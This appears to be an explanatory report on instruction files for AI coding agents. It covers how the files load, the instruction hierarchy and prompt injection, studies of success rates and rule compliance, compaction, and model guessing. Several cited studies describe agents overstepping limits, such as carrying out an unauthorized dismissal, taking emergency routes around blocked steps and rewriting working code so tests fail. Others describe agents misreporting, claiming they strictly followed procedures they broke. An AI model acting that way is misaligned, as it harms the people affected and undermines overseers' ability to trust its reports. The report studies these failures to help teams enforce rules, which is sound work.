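Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects. Of these, 26.3% had an instruction file, with a median length of 818 words. On average, 52.6% of the statements in a project's instructions were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. The most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it done, and about half the projects with instruction files had a rule about this.

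An instruction file can contain rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", and descriptions, such as "The project uses logging". A rule can be bad but not false, whereas the description becomes false when the team switches to something else. An agent that still repeats it makes the same mistake as an assistant that accurately quotes an out-of-date handbook.

An instruction can be worded as a rule when it only describes the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give the example "Use print() for progress messages", which may only record what the code did when somebody wrote the line. A rule can also rely on a fact, such as the name of a test command. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) warns that a wrong command is worse than none.

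The retailer could sort the lines in its own file like this:

| Line | Kind | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not edit files in `payments/` | Rule | Keep it, and block the edits outside the model too |
| Run `make test-returns` before you finish | Rule that relies on a fact | Keep it, and run the command whenever the build setup changes |
| Opened laptops have a 14-day return period | Description | Replace it with a pointer to the settings file that the program reads |
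| The service uses logging | Description | Delete it if the code makes this obvious |
| Write clean, maintainable code | Rule too vague to check | Delete it |

Microsoft recommends including in instruction files only what a model can't discover for itself, which rules out full directory listings. Anthropic advises writing instructions concrete enough to verify and keeping each file under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less reliably.

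### How the file reaches the model

Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md in the directory where the session starts and in every directory above it, and combines the files it finds, outermost first. It loads files from subdirectories only when the agent works there. Codex also combines files from the project's root down to the current directory, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Since the outermost files are added first, the rules specific to the code being worked on are the most likely to be left out.

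Claude Code can also skip an instruction file. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the current directory or above. So if a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops loading the team's rules for that developer. The command `/context all` lists what Claude Code loaded at the start, and Codex's session log records what Codex loaded. Checking these is safer than asking the model which files it has read, because the model could hallucinate the answer.

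Claude Code and Codex both put the instruction file's text in a user message ahead of the task. Claude Code adds a preamble stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior", and Codex wraps them in a tag marked as instructions. Source code instead arrives as the output of a tool that the agent uses to open the file.

This matters because developers train models to give some parts of the context priority over others, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has these levels, from highest to lowest:

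1. Root: fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets for a product or situation
3. Developer: instructions from the company that builds an application on the model
4. User: instructions from the person using it
5. Guideline: defaults that the context can override
6. No authority: tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages

The ranking protects users against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page or document that the agent will read. A model should treat such a command as information, unless a higher-ranking instruction gives the source authority. An instruction file can give a document this authority by telling the agent to follow the API guidelines in it.

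Because the instruction file is part of a user message, it outranks everything the agent reads through its tools, including the code the file describes. The *Model Spec* states an aim that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet, but Xu and Wu found that Codex and Claude Code usually followed a file even when it was outdated and contradicted the existing code.

The hierarchy doesn't settle every conflict between instruction files. According to OpenAI's documentation, the file closest to the current directory takes precedence, while Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either of two conflicting instructions. Anthropic calls the files "context, not enforced configuration". To block actions that must never happen, it recommends a hook, a command that the agent software runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. The retailer should use one to protect its payment code.

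### Whether agents complete more tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four pairs of agent and model on two sets of programming tasks. One was SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction files. For the other, they collected 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task once without a file and once with a file that a model had generated using the agent's recommended settings. It also attempted each of the 138 tasks with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests. The table gives success rates in percent.

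| Tasks and file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite, generated file | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| 138 tasks, no file | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| 138 tasks, generated file | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| 138 tasks, developers' file | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

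The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. For generated files against no file, it was 0.87 on SWE-bench Lite and 0.37 on the 138 tasks. For the developers' files against no file, it was 0.21, so neither kind of file differed significantly from having none. The developers' files beat the generated ones by 4.2 percentage points (p = 0.038), but this is fairly weak evidence because one of four comparisons can easily fall below 0.05 by chance.

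Based on the p-value, the developers' files could have changed the average success rate by anything from about −1 to +6 points, so the lack of a significant effect does not mean that the effect is zero.

Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the other set, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. Much of the extra cost probably came from agents following the files' instructions. The agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of that difference must come from the projects, since there is no reason to mention uv in the file for a project that doesn't use it.

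Overviews of the code didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and read it again, even though the text was already in its context. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeated existing documentation, so they removed all other documentation and reran three of the four pairs. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. An instruction file may therefore be more useful in a project that has little other documentation.

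*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no detectable effect. The study tested Codex on 17 tasks from three Python repositories and Claude Code on 15 of those tasks. The agents worked without a file, with the full file in the prompt, or with a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Three attempts at each combination of task, agent and setup gave 288 usable runs.

| Condition | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
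|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri's simulation found that it would miss a true difference of 30 points 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also estimates that the differences were below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These limits look tight mainly because agents passed or failed most of the tasks every time, whatever the condition, so the limits apply to these 17 tasks and not to programming in general.

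The failures offer a possible explanation. Khatri examined attempts that failed only a few tests and found none caused by a missing fact about the project. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Knowing the project's conventions would not have fixed that design. Instruction files may help more with tasks that depend on a private fact, but neither study set out to test this.

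### Why some agents worked faster

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a clear gain in efficiency. They gave Codex 124 tasks from ten repositories, each based on an accepted change of at most 100 lines. With the project's AGENTS.md, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and the median output fell by 16.6%. The median total number of tokens, which includes everything the model read, rose by 1.3%. The researchers didn't grade whether the code was correct and only inspected 50 outputs to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

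This is compatible with the other studies, because an agent can reach the same result sooner, and a shorter run isn't necessarily cheaper when the model also has to read the file. But it conflicts somewhat with the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, who saw the average number of steps rise from 12.1 to 13.6 when GPT-5.2 in Codex had the developers' file. Their tasks were larger, at 119 changed lines on average, and Lulla and colleagues had selected files that described the project's structure and conventions.

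Khatri suggests the earlier results differ because one team tested Codex and the other Claude. But two of the four pairs in Gloaguen's study used Codex, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The file's content may matter more, since an instruction to run more tests adds work and a warning about slow tests can save it. One of Khatri's repositories, the compiler opshin, had a file warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt and took 2,689 seconds. With the file, it ran the suite 2.4 times and took 2,066 seconds, or 23% less. This figure comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such change.

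### What the tests do not measure

None of these studies counted calls to functions, settings or packages that don't exist, and test pass rates are a poor substitute for that count. Python raises an error for a missing function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, and the tests for the 138 tasks ran 75% of the changed code on average, so an invented call in the rest could go unnoticed. An agent may also invent a function, see the error and correct it before finishing, which takes time but doesn't change the pass rate. It can also write working code but falsely report that it ran the whole test suite, which the pass rate wouldn't show either.

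Tests rarely check whether code follows a team's conventions. A function that uses print where the team wants logging will usually pass. The studies can therefore miss the main benefit many teams want from an instruction file.

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, came closer to testing knowledge of interfaces. They had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone, then ran the original tests on the results. A wrong function name would normally make a library fail these tests. Most of the rebuilt libraries compiled, but only 13% of those by GPT-5.4 passed every test, and none by Gemma 4 did. Files with more categories of information were not reliably better. The researchers did not separate invented interfaces from other errors, and unlike these agents, an agent in a real project can look at the code.

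*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that after teams adopted coding agents, code quality suffered almost only in repositories with no committed instructions for the agents. But this comparison is observational, and teams that write instructions may also review code more carefully.

No published controlled test appears to have measured whether CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md reduces invented interfaces. Zarzycki found 44 projects in which the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that its interfaces may differ from the model's training data. The warning addresses this problem, but its effect is unknown. The studies above didn't test standing instructions such as "say when you are unsure" either. The nearest evidence is Earn an Honest Dollar's small test, in which an instruction not to guess reduced invented details when a model extracted information from web pages. The model was given the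 page and had only that one task, so the result may not carry over to long programming sessions.

Standing instructions can change behaviour. In Xu and Wu's experiment, one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But those agents were choosing between two conventions they could see. An agent that mistakenly calls a nonexistent function has no such choice, and "do not invent functions" gives it no way to detect the mistake. "Before you call a library function, find its definition in the installed version" requires an action that can reveal the error, and a team can check the logs to see whether the agent took it. This instruction seems the better one to try first, but nobody has shown that it works.

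### A before-and-after test

The number of tasks depends on what the team wants to detect. Let D be the share of tasks whose result changes when the file is present, and d the share that improve minus the share that get worse. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the team needs roughly

n = (1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − d²))² / d²

tasks, each run once with the file and once without.

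| Outcome | Assumed change | Improved / worsened | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code passes all tests | 50% to 60% | 15% / 5% | 155 |
| Session contains an invented interface | 10% to 5% | 7% / 2% | 280 |
| Agent follows a particular rule | 30% to 80% | 54% / 4% | 16 |

The first figure falls within Khatri's range of 120 to 200. The approximation is rough for a figure as small as the last one, so 20 tasks would be safer. A small team can therefore find out in an afternoon whether its agent follows a new rule, but not whether the whole file makes its code more reliable.

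1. Choose the main outcome in advance. To count invented interfaces, use software that checks every import and call against the installed packages. Errors in the session logs can reveal inventions that the agent later corrected, but an agent that runs more tests will also uncover more of them.

2. Collect about 150 finished changes that came with tests, and restore the project to its state before each one. Hide the tests and the later history from the agent. Leave out tasks that it always passes or always fails, using separate trial runs to identify them. The result will then apply to tasks of middling difficulty. Repeat this selection for each agent, because 6 of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both agents were of middling difficulty for only one of them.

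3. Run every task with and without the file, in random order, with the same model and software version. Start each run from a fresh copy, confirm that the file loaded, and switch off any automatic memory that could carry notes from one run to the next. At the costs Gloaguen and colleagues measured for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, 155 pairs of runs would come to about $380.

4. Spend any remaining budget on new tasks before repeats. Repeats do help somewhat. In Khatri's simulation with 17 tasks, going from three to ten repeats raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which is still too low.

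5. Count the tasks that changed. If the file fixed 23 and broke 8, coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time, so the file probably helps. If it fixed 12 and broke 10, the test has found no clear benefit, and the team should compare the cost of the two sets of runs and read the ten failures before deciding which lines to keep.

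## Keeping instructions in force in long sessions and changing projects

A rule that an agent follows in a short test can fail later. During a long session, the agent may stop following it, or the software may remove it from the context to make room. Over months, the project may change until the rule describes code that no longer exists. Repeating or enforcing the rule can help with the first two problems but makes the third worse.

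### Compliance within one session

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how well Claude Code follows one simple rule. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. A script checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions across five programming tasks. Without the instruction, the agent never added the comment.

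| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file; two files; two files plus others in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, the data favour no effect. For position and the number of files, an effect of up to about 6 percentage points remains possible. Following Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines therefore made no detectable difference for this rule, though a rule that takes judgment to apply might be followed less reliably in a long file.

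Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code. The odds of compliance (the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it) were about 5.6% lower with each further function. At that rate, an agent with a 90% chance of complying on the first function would have an 89.5% chance on the second, 83.5% on the eleventh and 74% on the twenty-first. The 90% start is only an illustration, since average compliance was well below that.

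The trend also varied by task and file type. It was flat on average for the task of adding a login system, but when the agent built an analytics dashboard, the odds of compliance fell by 17% per function, which would take compliance from 90% at the first function to 59% by the eleventh. In the dashboard's component files, compliance dropped from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on, but it stayed high in page and layout files. McMillan noticed the trend while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so the result needs to be replicated. A team that wants such a comment in every function can run a script like McMillan's after each session and have the agent add the missing ones.

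### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared rules that forbid something with rules that require something. The test covered 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. On the second turn of each session, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long incident report, and software checked the report against all eight rules.

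The study's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements held. Those figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, and one rule, the ban on bullet points. The same model's results for all eight rules, with 30 runs behind each figure, are more mixed:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
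| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Compliance fell sharply for two prohibitions and mostly held steady for the other three. Gamage published results by rule for only three other models. Gemma 4 31B broke the bullet-point ban twice in 363 runs and otherwise followed every rule. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required "[AUDIT-OK]" in more than half of its reports. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal with nearly the opposite result. When a model had to do a demanding task at the same time, its compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, and its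 compliance with requirements due at the end of the answer fell most.

A rule may be more likely to fail when it goes against a strong habit, such as using bullet points and code blocks in incident reports. The model's own replies could add to this, since each reply that begins with "STATUS:" or breaks the ban on bullet points is an example for the next one to follow. Gamage's design can't separate this effect from a loss of attention to the original rule. Gamage also didn't test a security rule such as "never reveal passwords", so applying the result to such rules is an extrapolation.

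The way the rules reached the models may matter too. The models read them in a file they had opened, which ranks below an instruction from the user. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference in 97 office scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. Twelve open-weight models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document. Telling the agents to keep going until the task was done raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%.

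Forgetting can't explain most of these violations. In 98.3% of cases where the rule was in a document, the agent had already opened the relevant text, and in 89% of a sample it had written the rule down before breaking it. Without the push to finish, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in at most 6.2%. A team should therefore put its most important rules in the instructions rather than in a handbook they mention, and test the model it uses.

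### Reminders and early changes

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance drops below 50%. For Mistral Large 3 and a ban on bullet points, that happened at about turn 11, with a margin of error from turn 5 to turn 17. However, the experiment didn't test reminders, and 50% is far too late for an important rule. Kutomanov's review contains better evidence. In one test with up to 20 turns, repeating all requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points, and in Mittal's experiment a repeated instruction often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

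Longer conversations make the problem worse. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests how well models follow constraints over 50 turns, and Kutomanov reports that performance fell by more than 11% with one constraint and more than 38% with several. A turn counts as a success only if the reply meets every active constraint, which partly explains the gap. The test also dropped the oldest text when a conversation exceeded a model's context window, so some models may no longer have had the constraint in their input.

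Some changes in behaviour aren't gradual. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions and tested 23 models on one of them. They copied the session at several points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. Compared with filler text of equal length, the real session moved 17 of the models at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant style on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Compaction neither removed it nor reliably made it worse.

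One short exchange that restated the assistant's role and showed the expected format restored the usual style in nearly all the models measured. Placebo exchanges suggest that this works as a general reset and that the exact reminder matters little. The main measure was style, so the results provide little evidence about project rules, although some models also began to add text when asked for only a command.

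### What compaction removes

Compaction replaces older text with a summary, which can describe what happened well but still lose the wording a rule depends on. If "Never issue a refund above €200 without a manager's approval" becomes "Follow the refund policy", the agent no longer has a limit to apply.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured this loss on 20 real agent configurations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress the text to half its length with Claude Code's compaction prompt, which included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. Only 53% of the rules remained after one round, and 10% after five. Each round after the first kept about two thirds of the remaining rules on average. Three other models kept 45% to 52% in the first round, so the problem isn't specific to Sonnet.

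The result applies to rules that are in the text being summarized. If the software reloads the instruction file from disk after compaction, the rules in that file come back even if the summary omitted them, but a rule the user typed midway through the session is lost if the summary omits it. A team can check which rules remain by triggering compaction manually and reading the resulting context.

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose a method that treats different kinds of text differently:

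1. A classifier labels each item as a constraint, procedure, belief, preference or past event. If it is too unsure to choose, the item counts as a constraint.
2. The software copies constraints and procedures word for word and removes duplicates.
3. If these alone exceed the available space, the software stops and reports "Unsafe" instead of dropping some of them.
4. Otherwise, it compresses beliefs and preferences into the remaining space and reduces past events to placeholders.
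5. A final check looks for the core of every constraint in the result. It restores any that are missing, or reports "Unsafe" if they don't fit.

This method kept 100% of the rules at half the original length, 95% at a quarter and 80% at a tenth, compared with 53%, 39% and 24% for Claude Code's prompt. The 100% mostly follows from the design, because the score covers only rules that the classifier labelled, and the method copies exactly those. If the classifier misses a rule, the method doesn't protect it, and losing it doesn't lower the score.

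Rules worded as facts are the easiest to miss. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids prescribing penicillin without containing "never" or "must". About half of the safety sentences the researchers sampled from US drug labels had this form. When they rewrote 50 safety rules as plain statements, keyword patterns recognized none of them and GPT-5.4 mini recognized 62%. The same model recognized 90% when asked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe. The retailer can make its rules easier to classify by writing "Never issue a refund above €200 without a manager's approval" instead of "Managers approve refunds above €200".

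Protecting rules also means losing facts. With the text shortened to half its length, the method preserved 50% of beliefs, while cutting off the end preserved 75%. An agent that has kept its rules but lost the name of a database table may guess the name.

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, shorten an agent's history without summarizing it. They argue that a mostly complete summary is risky because the model treats it as complete and doesn't reopen the original files. Their software keeps the system prompt, the task description and the latest turns in full. It cuts older turns to short excerpts and replaces long tool results with a record of which tool produced them, so that the agent can run it again. Each time the software shortens the history, it works only from the original text and discards the previous shortened version.

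GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code solved 76.7% of the tasks in a command-line test with this method, compared with 71.0% with Claude Code's own compaction at the same context size. The researchers didn't count how many rules survived. By design, a rule that the user adds mid-session is lost after two compactions unless someone repeats it or moves it into the instructions that the software always keeps.

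### When the file no longer matches the code

Retaining an instruction perfectly does harm when the instruction is wrong. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. In 320 runs, they asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature, with and without an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file. Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file.

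In 79 of 80 runs, Claude Code told the user at the end that the instruction file and the code disagreed, yet 86.2% of its choices in these runs followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to match the file, and in 17 of them this made the project's original tests fail. These results fit the instruction hierarchy, under which an instruction file outranks the code an agent reads with its tools.

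The added instruction was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever code and documentation disagree, and to report each disagreement. It moved 91.4% of choices to the code's conventions and led both agents to report conflicts in all 160 runs, and every test passed.

Xu and Wu tested only cases in which the file was outdated, but sometimes the code is outdated instead. Suppose the retailer decides to replace print with logging and adds this rule to its file while 200 modules still use print. Like the agents in the experiment, an agent would find that the file and the code disagree, with no sign of which is newer. It would therefore probably follow the code and add more of the print calls that the team wants to remove.

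If agents behave the same way in both situations, a simple calculation shows when the sentence is worth adding. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the code is right. The share of correct choices is then

without the sentence: 0.042r + 0.901(1 − r)

with the sentence: at most 0.914r + 0.086(1 − r)

The two are equal when r is about one half. If the code is right in 80% of disagreements, the sentence raises the share of correct choices from 21% to about 75%. If the code is right in only 20%, the sentence lowers it from 73% to about 25%.

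The first case is a mature project with a neglected file, and the second is a project in the middle of a migration. The retailer can keep the sentence and name the exception in the file: "We are moving from print to logging. Use logging in new code even where nearby code uses print." It should also limit the sentence to coding conventions, or an agent might see existing code that logs customers' addresses and assume it may do the same. Nobody has tested either addition. Reporting disagreements is useful whichever source is out of date, because a person can then correct it.

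Outdated instruction files are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed after the first commit. They also cite a survey of 356 public repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. The problem also occurs in well-maintained projects such as Codex, where an instruction file in its repository told agents for 24 days to update a deleted document.

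### Why instruction files keep growing

Teams that do edit their files mostly add to them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled, and the median file ended with 39. Two thirds of deleted instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, where one commit removed at least three quarters of the file. After a rewrite, files grew by 4.8% per commit, up from 2.8% before.

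Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there. Adding a line takes a minute, but nobody can delete one safely without knowing which failure it was meant to prevent, and only 0.9% of instructions included a reason. The chance of deletion fell with age, whereas it should have risen if instructions mainly went out of date. Good instructions surviving longer could also explain the fall, but a statistical model of that idea fitted the data worse.

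In one experiment, models maintained prompts over 51 rounds with only partial feedback on what had failed. Without comments, the prompts ended up 211% larger than a reference set of instructions. When the maintaining model could add a comment giving the reason for each instruction, they ended up 1.4% larger. The model that carried out the task never received the comments, and both versions met 44% of the hidden requirements, so the comments limited growth without improving results. In a shorter test of 15 rounds, comments copied from unrelated tasks also kept prompts small, which leaves some doubt about how much the reasons themselves contributed. Still, writing down reasons takes little effort, and a person who wants to delete a rule needs them anyway.

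### Long policies and many rules at once

McMillan's agents did no worse with one rule in a 500-line file than in a 25-line file. Following many rules in the same answer is harder. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models between 1 and 20 formatting and content rules at once. With one rule, all three followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5 mini 20%.

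Part of this fall was unavoidable because the researchers combined rules at random, and some rules contradict each other. An answer can't be both at most 50 words long and at least 150, and valid JSON (a strict data format) can't contain the headings that other rules demanded. Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 were impossible to satisfy, and a random set of 20 rules contains about 12 of those pairs on average. Real instruction files can also contain contradictions, and the model won't raise an error when it drops a rule.

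Rewriting the rules helped weaker models follow them. Sonnet 4.6 grouped the rules, merged overlaps and added a note on which rule takes precedence in a conflict. On sets of 8 to 20 rules, this raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 points for Gemini, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself. If two rules can't both be followed, a precedence note doesn't change that, so a person still has to delete one.

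Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that met every rule, whatever the format or the rules' position in the prompt. This measure is strict, but it is relevant when every rule matters. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in only 1.7% of answers, if the failures were independent.

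Company policies are long and contain many interlocking rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Scripts checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task, including whether the agent had taken actions it should not have. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. Most leading configurations stayed below 25%, though newer models probably do better. If the criteria were independent, a 36.2% pass rate would mean meeting each one about 92% of the time. Allowing one failed criterion per attempt raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%.

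The single failure was often the one that mattered most. Under one handbook, only two named people could authorize a dismissal. A vice-president who was neither of them ordered one, and GPT-5.5 looked for the written authorization, found none and carried out the dismissal anyway. In another task, a medical test had expired one day before the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the test report and stated that it had strictly followed the procedure.

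Nearly every failed attempt ended with such an assurance. These assurances are themselves hallucinations, and a manager who reads nothing else will miss the violation. Panavas and colleagues attribute the failures to a policy's influence fading with distance. However, they didn't vary the distance, and Lee's agents also broke rules they had just written down. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard limits with software outside the model.

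### A maintenance procedure

The retailer should first work out which rules a program could check, and have a program enforce those. The program can be a hook, a linter (which checks code without running it) or a test (which runs the code and compares the result with the expected one).

| Rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Do not edit files in `payments/` | File permissions and a hook that rejects the edit |
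| Run `make test-returns` before finishing | Hook at the end of the session, repeated when someone proposes to merge the change |
| Use logging, not print | Linter |
| Begin every function with the audit comment | Linter |
| Accept opened laptops for 14 days | Test that tries a return on day 14 and on day 15 |
| No refund above €200 without approval | The refund program itself, which rejects the request |
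| Prefer the simpler design when two would work | Prose and human review |

1. **Block the result, not just one route to it.** In Lee's sample, the most common way to break a rule was to use an emergency option after the normal route had failed. A hook that stops the editing tool doesn't help if the agent can change the same file with a shell command. Try the forbidden action by several routes before relying on the block.

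2. **Keep a short line of prose for each block.** It saves the agent a failed attempt and can tell it what to do instead, such as stop and report. For style rules, the linter's error message usually does this job, and the line can go.

3. **Load the remaining rules only where they apply.** The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes rule files with a list of paths, which Claude Code loads when it works on a matching file. This reduces the number of rules in force at once. Check that each file loads as intended, because Claude Code applies a rule everywhere if it can't read the header with the paths. With a 200,000-token window, it also cuts off files loaded in this way after 40,000 characters.

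4. **Record a reason, an owner and a date for every rule.** "Added in March after an agent deleted the test database" tells the next person what to check before removing the line. The reason can go in the commit message or a separate document, so that it takes up no space in the context.

5. **Change the rule and the code together.** Whoever replaces print with logging should update the instruction file in the same commit. A script can check every proposed change for paths and commands in the file that no longer exist. It can't detect an outdated convention, so have agents report disagreements and assign someone to resolve them. During a migration, state which convention is the new one.

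6. **Start a new session for each task, and restore the rules after compaction.** Add any rule that a user gave during the session to a file that the software reloads. Repeat the few rules that no program can enforce just before the step where they matter, such as writing to a customer.

7. **Test deletions.** Every few months, pick the rules whose reason no longer seems to apply, remove them in a copy of the project and run about 20 tasks that used to trigger the problem. This will reveal a large change in compliance but miss a rare failure. A rule against a rare but costly failure should stay, preferably as a hook or a test.

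## Getting the model to decline when it does not know

Asking a model to answer only if it knows does not reliably stop it from guessing. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so "I don't know" would have been a better response than any of them.

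Developers can make models decline more often by changing how they score and train them. A company that rents a model can choose one that declines readily and set a confidence threshold below which its system does not show an answer.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. If an answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

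A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = t / (1 − t).

A test designer who wants answers only above 50% confidence should therefore set a penalty of 1 point. The penalty is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for 75%, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

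The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

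Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each test question so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models. The table shows the models' results without a stated rule, and their net scores (right minus wrong) both without and with one. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
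|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

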